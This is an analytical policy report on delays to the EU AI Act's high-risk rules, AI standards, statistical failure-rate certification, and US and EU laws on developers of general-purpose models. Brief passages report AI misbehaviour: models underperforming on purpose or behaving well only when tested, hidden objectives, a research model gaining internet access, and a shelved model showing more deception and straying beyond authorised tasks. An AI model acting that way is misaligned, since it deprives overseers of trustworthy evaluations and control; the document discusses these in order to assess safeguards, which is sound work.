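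A system can also be high-risk because its use appears on a list in the Act. The list includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, as well as systems that triage emergency patients.

The amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that warns a waterworks of a dangerous loss of pressure would therefore be high-risk, but software that schedules pumps to save electricity would not, unless a bad schedule could endanger someone. For listed uses, a developer can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk, but must document its reasons and register the system.

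The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on these distinctions by February 2026. They were still in draft that June, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

### What developers must show, and to whom

Articles 9 to 15 set the main requirements. The developer must identify risks and reduce them to an acceptable level, use suitable data, document the system, ensure it keeps logs, give deployers clear instructions and allow for human oversight. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and maintaining the product.

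None of these articles sets a maximum failure rate. If software misses 8% of bleeds on brain scans, the developer must argue that this is appropriate, and the assessor must decide whether to agree.

*Conformity assessment* is the procedure for checking a product against the requirements before sale. For medical AI, the notified body that assesses the device under medical device law will check the AI Act's requirements at the same time. For AI in power and water supply, the developer checks its own documents and quality system, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. Public authorities can inspect the product later, but no outsider has to examine it before a utility installs it.

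Some other product laws, such as the one on toys, let manufacturers avoid outside assessment if they follow official standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it also follows standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Until a complete set exists, the manufacturer will need a notified body to assess the product.

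### How the standards fell behind

A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists it, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission's request, these are the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for high-risk AI. Developers may use other methods if they can persuade the assessor, called a notified body, that those methods are good enough. Suppose one company tests its software on 500 scans from one hospital and another uses 5,000 scans from ten. Without a standard, one notified body might accept the smaller test while another rejected it.

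In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. If national members supported a draft in the public consultation, the bodies could publish it without the usual final vote and leave any comments for the next version, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Small groups of experts already active in the work would finish the drafts, as described in *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. This saves time but makes it harder for patient groups or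 small hospitals to join late or to get a weak draft changed.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It became usable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a clearer route to compliance with Article 17. A developer can follow it and still not know how many scans to test or how many errors are too many. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards site, listed risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity among the drafts still unfinished.

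### The new dates

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation postponed the duties for listed uses, including infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

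The European Union gave two main reasons for changing the dates in the regulation's preamble. Standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the rules. Keeping the old dates would have raised compliance costs by more than the EU thought justified.

The Commission had wanted the duties to start a fixed period after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with the present dates as the latest possible start dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for fixed dates more easily, and the duties will begin even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers pass another amendment.

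Notified bodies also need time. The European Union lets bodies already approved under product laws assess high-risk AI if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The designation will specify which technologies a body can assess, and generative AI has its own code. A body competent to assess image-reading software may therefore be unable to assess a tool like Prof. Valmed.

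### Systems already on the market

The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant start date, unless its design later changes significantly. If even one unit was lawfully on the market before that date, the developer can keep selling identical units afterwards without a new certificate.

Suppose a company first sells software that flags bleeding on brain scans to a European hospital in March 2027.

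| Date | Event | Effect on the software |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | First sale | A notified body has certified it under medical device law only |
| 2 August 2027 | Original start date for AI in medical devices | None, because the EU moved the date |
| 2 August 2028 | New start date | The existing design is exempt, and new hospitals can still buy it |
| May 2029 | The company replaces the underlying model | The new version probably has to meet all the high-risk rules |
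| 2 August 2030 | Final date for systems intended for public authorities | Even an unchanged version must comply if it is intended for them |

A rival that launched an identical product in September 2028 would have to comply from the first day. The 2030 deadline could matter a great deal in countries where the state runs most hospitals, but the amendment does not specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

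It is also unclear what makes a change "significant". The original Act's preamble equates this with a "substantial modification", a change that the developer did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended use. But an exempt product has never had an assessment under the AI Act, so its developer could not have planned for changes in one. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as significant, and correcting a spelling mistake on the screen would not. It is less clear whether retraining the software to catch more bleeds in children would count.

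The exemption can discourage improvements, because a developer that leaves its product unchanged avoids the new rules. Device law limits this problem, since it still requires manufacturers to correct dangerous faults. A developer may also be forced to change its product. If the company that supplies the underlying model shuts it down, as OpenAI plans to do with GPT-4o, switching to another model could end the exemption.

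### The dispute over the delay

In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause, objecting that the Act would take effect without common standards. The next month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. France and Germany later supported a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. Banks were among those that welcomed the delay when it came (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

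More than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the package of changes to digital law that included the delay because they saw the package as a rollback of fundamental rights. The EU's data protection authorities also raised concerns about postponing the high-risk rules. Opponents of a delay can point out that companies had known the requirements since 2024, and that people harmed by an AI system during the delay would lack the protections lawmakers had promised.

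Notified bodies still assess medical software under device law, so the delay removes less protection in hospitals than one might conclude from these objections. Patients have to wait for the additional rules on training data, logs and human oversight. Utilities still have their general duties to provide a safe service. But under the exemption, every product that reaches the market during the extra year can stay outside the high-risk rules even after the delay ends, for as long as its design stays the same, unless it is intended for public authorities.

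Some critics of the Act were also dissatisfied with the amendment. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment mostly delayed those demands. On this view, developers will face the same excessive requirements in 2027 and 2028.

### Does a delay produce standards?

The record so far suggests that pressure helped. The standards bodies missed two deadlines with no evident penalty. They adopted their emergency measures in October 2025, when the duties were ten months away and the Commission had not yet proposed a delay. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), while the old date was still in force. In the three months after the postponement, no second harmonised standard appeared.

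This is weak evidence, though. Three months is a short time in standards work, and by June the experts knew that a delay was likely. Keeping the old date would not have produced the missing drafts by August, so infrastructure developers would have had to assess themselves against requirements that nobody had yet turned into tests. Many would probably have produced documents that proved little.

The first standard took a little under a year to go from the start of public consultation to recognition as a harmonised standard. The draft standard on risk management is dated June 2026 in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body. At the same pace, developers could rely on it from about June 2027, six months before the infrastructure duties begin and 14 months before the medical ones. Another delay of six months would leave infrastructure developers no time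 to apply it.

The Commission can write substitute specifications if standards are late. Under the amendment, it should have support ready "in due time" but faces no consequence if it does not. If the Commission had to publish its own specifications whenever a standard missed a set date, the standards bodies would face more pressure to finish on time, because they would risk losing control of the content.

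Faster work also makes openness more important. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Standards for medical AI will affect how much risk patients bear, and some of the experts who draft them come from companies that sell AI.

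### A certificate based on a failure rate

Even a complete set of standards might not define how safe is safe enough. Levy and Perl observe that current AI standards deal almost entirely with how companies work, and they propose certifying results instead. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and define the operating domain, meaning the conditions and disturbances the system must cope with, such as glare or a scratched lens. A statistical tool would then calculate an upper bound on the failure rate in that domain, and the system would pass if the bound was no higher than δ.

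Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. The tool, called RoMA, takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many randomly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records how much confidence the system gives to the most likely wrong answer. It then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and rescales them if they don't. If the scores for image *i* have mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and a score above *c* means failure, the estimated chance of failure is

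*p*ᵢ = 1 − Φ((*c* − μᵢ)/σᵢ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. An extended version, gRoMA, repeats this for *n* images and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. For a certificate with confidence 1 − α, the standard one-sided form requires

*p̄* + √(ln(1/α)/(2*n*)) ≤ δ

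The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so an assessor could use it on a commercial product that reports its confidence scores. But the margin shrinks slowly as *n* grows. At 95% confidence, *n* must be at least about 1.5/δ², even if the average *p̄* is zero. The table compares this with the rule of three.

| Acceptable failure rate | Cases needed under the rule of three | Images needed with Hoeffding's inequality |
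|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.5 billion billion |

In the braking example, the limit is one in a billion, and verifying it at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion images. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and suggest research into alternatives. Tighter bounds exist for cases where nearly all the estimates are close to zero, and using them could reduce these numbers enormously.

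A tighter bound would not fix the normality assumption. Suppose one disturbance in 10,000 makes the system miss a pedestrian, because it hits a narrow weakness in the model. A test with 1,000 disturbed copies would miss that weakness about 90% of the time. The scores it collected could look normally distributed, and the tool might estimate a failure rate of one in a billion, which is 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl recognise that missing a narrow weakness could lead regulators to certify an unsafe system.

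The tool also starts only from images that the system classifies correctly. If the system misses 5% of pedestrians in clear conditions, the calculation leaves those images out. The result measures how well correct classifications hold up when the images are disturbed, so a regulator would have to measure ordinary errors separately. Someone would also have to convert failures per image into failures per hour of driving, because the example borrows an aviation limit that is set per hour.

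RoMA has done well in small trials. On the 300-neuron aviation networks, its estimates were within 1% of the exact answers. In a test of a language model with typing errors, it estimated that 94.44% of answers would stay stable, when the true figure was 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is 17 times as large as a failure limit of one in 10,000. The scores in tests with typing errors also often failed the normality check, and RoMA's formal guarantee doesn't hold when that happens. Levy and Perl suggest then testing a different disturbance, such as replacing words with similar ones. If Prof. Valmed were certified that way, the certificate would not cover doctors' typing errors.

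Levy and Perl use the braking system as an illustration and report no results from a real one. They exclude deliberate attacks, unfairness between groups, and conditions outside the defined domain.

A regulator could adopt the first stage without RoMA. For a tool that answers questions about drug doses, the regulator could define the types of question and allow at most one harmful answer in 1,000. A notified body could then ask for 3,000 independent, representative answers that experts have checked and found harmless. Levy and Perl say no major jurisdiction has set such limits for AI. They want regulators to set them after public debate, because engineers cannot settle how much risk patients should accept.

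## What must developers of general-purpose models prove or promise?

A notified body checks a medical product such as Prof. Valmed, and a water regulator holds a waterworks responsible for the software it installs. Neither examines the general-purpose model that the software may be built on. The FDA's discussion paper likewise suggests evaluating the finished device "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. If the model has a fault that the product's own tests miss, the hospital or utility depends on what the model's developer has done about it.

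The EU, California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of general-purpose models directly. Their laws require safety plans, disclosures and incident reports. None requires developers to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, and none sets a deadline for developing the safety methods that are still missing.

### Four laws compared

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most developers must give the companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents.

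These developers can show compliance by following an official code of practice. Those who follow it write a *safety framework*, which is a policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks, and a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable. That report is the closest thing to proof of safety in any of the four laws. But the developer itself judges whether the risks are acceptable and does not have to wait for the European Commission to agree. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or recall a model.

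The three American laws share much of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and put the main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires these developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model with a summary of its risk assessments, but may wait until the day of release. New York's RAISE Act copies many of these duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual independent audit. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier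 AI*.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the main duties | Models above 10^25 calculations | Models above 10^26, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Goes to the Commission under the code, with a public summary where necessary | Public | Public | Public, from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
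| Outside audit | No annual audit, but the code calls for outside testing of many models | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
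| Regulator must approve proof of safety before release | No | No | No | No |
| Date by which missing safety methods must exist | No | No | No | No |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The American fines are small for the developers that the main duties cover. Even the smallest of these, with annual revenue of $500 million, takes in $1 million in less than a day.

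New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, a requirement that resembles a licence. Illinois has a similar rule. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* shows that New York's statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but contains nothing about whether the model is safe.

### What hospitals and utilities get from these laws

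The American laws target catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

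Suppose an update makes a model misread kidney test results, and 60 patients in 40 hospitals die over six months because doctors follow the resulting dosing advice. These deaths would fall outside the definition, since they come from many separate errors and the model did none of the listed things. Device law might cover the fault, but only through the medical products built on the model. The definition covers utilities better, because a model's attack on a power company's computers could well meet it if the model acted on its own and did enough damage.

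Customers may not hear about the incidents that developers report. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. A hospital could learn from the summary that an incident had occurred, but not that it involved the model inside the hospital's software.

Developers never have to meet the main duties for some models in medical products. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4o, the model that Prof. Valmed reportedly ran on, but the figure is probably between the European and American thresholds. The EU gave developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance, but OpenAI will have shut down the standard versions of GPT-4o for outside software by then.

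### Harder requirements that lawmakers dropped

Earlier versions of the state laws were stricter. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill.

New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The text Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December also required an annual independent audit, according to Mondaq's *New York enacts RAISE Act for AI transparency amid federal preemption debate*. The final version of March 2026 has neither the ban nor the audit requirement. Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's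 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

Illinois brought the audit back with some useful protections. The auditor can read unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a developer that follows a weak framework could pass.

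All three states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so developers have a reason to promise little. A company takes a legal risk if it writes "we will stop training if our safeguards fail", but almost none if it writes "we may consider stopping". New York's wording may help slightly, because the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) obliges developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them only to describe how they approach it.

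### Safety cases

A framework describes what a developer will do with all its models, whereas in a safety case the developer argues that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. Each safety case has a claim, one or more arguments for it, and evidence for each argument. For example, a developer could argue in three ways that its new model will not carry out a damaging cyberattack on a power company.

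| Argument | Evidence | How the argument could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill | Security specialists spent 500 hours trying to make it break into a copy of a utility's network, and it never succeeded | Someone finds a better prompt or gives it better tools, or the model underperformed on purpose |
| Safeguards would stop it | Testers attempted 300 attacks through the model, and the safeguards blocked them all | Real attackers use a method that the testers did not try |
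| The model would not try | It attempted no attack in 3,000 tasks that gave it the chance | It behaves well only when it recognises a test |

By the rule of three, the 300 blocked attempts support a claim that fewer than about 1% of similar attacks would get through. As models become more capable, developers can no longer argue that the models lack the skill to cause harm. They have to argue instead that safeguards would prevent it or that the model would not try. Behavioural tests are too weak to show that a model would not try, because a model with a hidden objective could pass them all. No accepted method yet provides stronger evidence.

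OpenAI now uses safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says a model must pass one review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company itself decides whether the evidence is good enough.

### How the frameworks score

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 that had appeared. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every one. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others reviewed all the scores.

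Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science. No developer set a substantial measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking more than 99% of attempts to bypass them. The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without such protections.

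These scores are based on documents, so they may misjudge a company that does more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without publishing the evaluation results its framework had promised. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, and a low score means that a framework falls short of practices that older industries have had decades to develop.

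Mistral AI and five other developers had not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one, so none of the eight had a framework to score. A hospital or utility may still use their models, several of which anyone can download.

### Plans for methods that do not exist yet

One criterion is whether a developer has a credible plan for *assurance processes*, the methods that would provide positive evidence that a highly capable model will not escape control. Such a plan is the closest thing in the frameworks to a timeline for safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind shared the highest score, 25%, which on the scale used by Stelling and colleagues means limited information and undeveloped details.

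OpenAI and Anthropic said they intended to develop such methods but did not explain how. Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches to models at its highest level of concern. It was unclear whether any of the three would have to have working methods before its models approached a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI listed what the methods should establish, for example that a model cannot carry out certain tasks by itself, but set no measurable test of whether they had done so.

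Commitments to halt development if safeguards proved inadequate were a little firmer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each scored 50% for these policies, although xAI promised only that it "may" shut a system down. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the scoring. Critics complain that the company no longer commits to pausing unilaterally, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

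The EU's code asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, but not when they will have the methods to show that such a model is safe. A developer could report that it expects to reach the next level in nine months without saying whether its safety research will be ready by then.

An evidence deadline in medicine settles in advance what happens if the evidence fails to arrive, without guaranteeing that a study will succeed. Developers of general-purpose models can fairly object that nobody can schedule a discovery, but they could still make a comparable promise by naming a test, a pass mark and a consequence. For example, a developer might undertake to find the hidden objective in at least 19 of 20 models that outside researchers had secretly trained to have one, while wrongly flagging no more than one in 100 ordinary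 models. Until it passed, it would not train a model above a stated level of capability.

A promise tied to capability would work better than one tied to a calendar date. If progress were faster than expected, a model could become dangerous before the date arrived, and if it were slower, the developer might have to stop for no reason. But developers usually measure their own models' capability, so an outside body would have to run or check that test too.

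### Should models need approval before release?

Under a licensing scheme, a developer could not release a powerful model until a public authority approved it. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require advanced models to go through a federal testing programme before release. Developers that avoided the programme would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

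Anthropic has circulated a different bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

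The two approaches differ mainly in who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe within a year, and neither the developer nor the government can refine that estimate. If the law required the developer to show that the risk was below one in 1,000, the model would stay off the market. If the government had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, a 5% chance over a year would probably not be enough, and the developer could release the model. The government would also have to build its case largely from information that the developer holds.

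Supporters of prior approval argue that some harm cannot be undone, particularly once a developer has published a model's weights. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include universities and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set limits in advance and keep the ability to shut a model down.

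Opponents of licensing can point out that no test yet exists for an authority to apply, so it would have to refuse every powerful model or approve some on weak evidence. Official approval might then make hospitals less careful. Licensing could also favour large companies that can afford the process, and one country's licensing rules would not stop a developer abroad from publishing a model. Few governments seem ready to run such a scheme. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it examined were weak in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

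Even the current laws face opposition from people who think they go too far. Wiley notes that New York's law conflicts with the Trump administration's wish to replace differing state rules with a single federal law. From January 2027, a developer that operates nationally will have to meet three sets of state rules, though their shared wording reduces the extra work.

A licence limited to dangerous capabilities would also do little for ordinary safety in hospitals. A model could pass every test on weapons and cyberattacks and still give wrong drug doses, so medical regulators would have to test the product anyway.

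### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI restrained itself three times in 2026 without a regulator's order. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

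OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

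These events show that a leading developer can stop at short notice and will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. They also show that internal tests can catch serious faults before customers build on a model. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and withdrawn it three months later, device makers that had adopted it would have had to replace it.

The pauses are much weaker evidence that voluntary restraint is enough. Outsiders do not know what score GPT-6.1 Astra needed, how far it fell short, or how much better its successor did. The public is also more likely to hear about the releases a company stops than about those it allows despite doubts. The pauses were short, and the one in September followed a containment failure that the company's precautions had not prevented.

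That failure also shows the limits of both kinds of law. A licence required only at release would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model. California's definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer would probably not have to report a model that gained internet access without doing either. California does require large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but it keeps them confidential.

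### Master files

The FDA has suggested a voluntary, confidential file for model developers, called a *master file*, that would let the agency learn about a model without regulating its developer. A company that built a medical device on the model could refer to the file in its own application if the developer gave permission. FDA staff would read the file without showing it to the device maker.

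The FDA already uses such files for drugs. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares the idea to a gel capsule whose manufacturer wants to keep the recipe secret. The FDA needs to know what is in the capsule before it can assess the drug inside. The model, unlike a capsule, may change after the device is on sale.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what a file might contain, including the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures, results on medical benchmarks and for different patient groups, and commitments about updates. If 40 companies built devices on a model whose file showed that it often confuses adult and child doses, the FDA could ask all 40 for tests on children's cases. Without the file, each company would have to find the problem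 on its own, and some might miss it.

The file would not count as approval of the model. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves. They might have to do so without knowing what the FDA had read, and the hospitals that bought their products would know even less. The EU instead requires model developers to give documentation directly to the companies that build on their models. Those companies learn more that way, but developers may be more candid in a file that only a regulator can read.

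Because the files would be voluntary, developers with the most to hide could choose not to submit one. The FDA could encourage them to submit by asking for more testing of any device whose model has no file. Device makers would then have a reason to choose models with files, and a developer that refused would lose medical customers. The agency could also count a file only if the developer promised enough notice before changing or retiring the model, which would help with sudden shutdowns like GPT-4o's.

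None of this is likely to happen soon. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. Power and water companies can't expect a similar arrangement, because their regulators usually receive no application to which a developer could attach a file. These companies still have to rely on their contracts.
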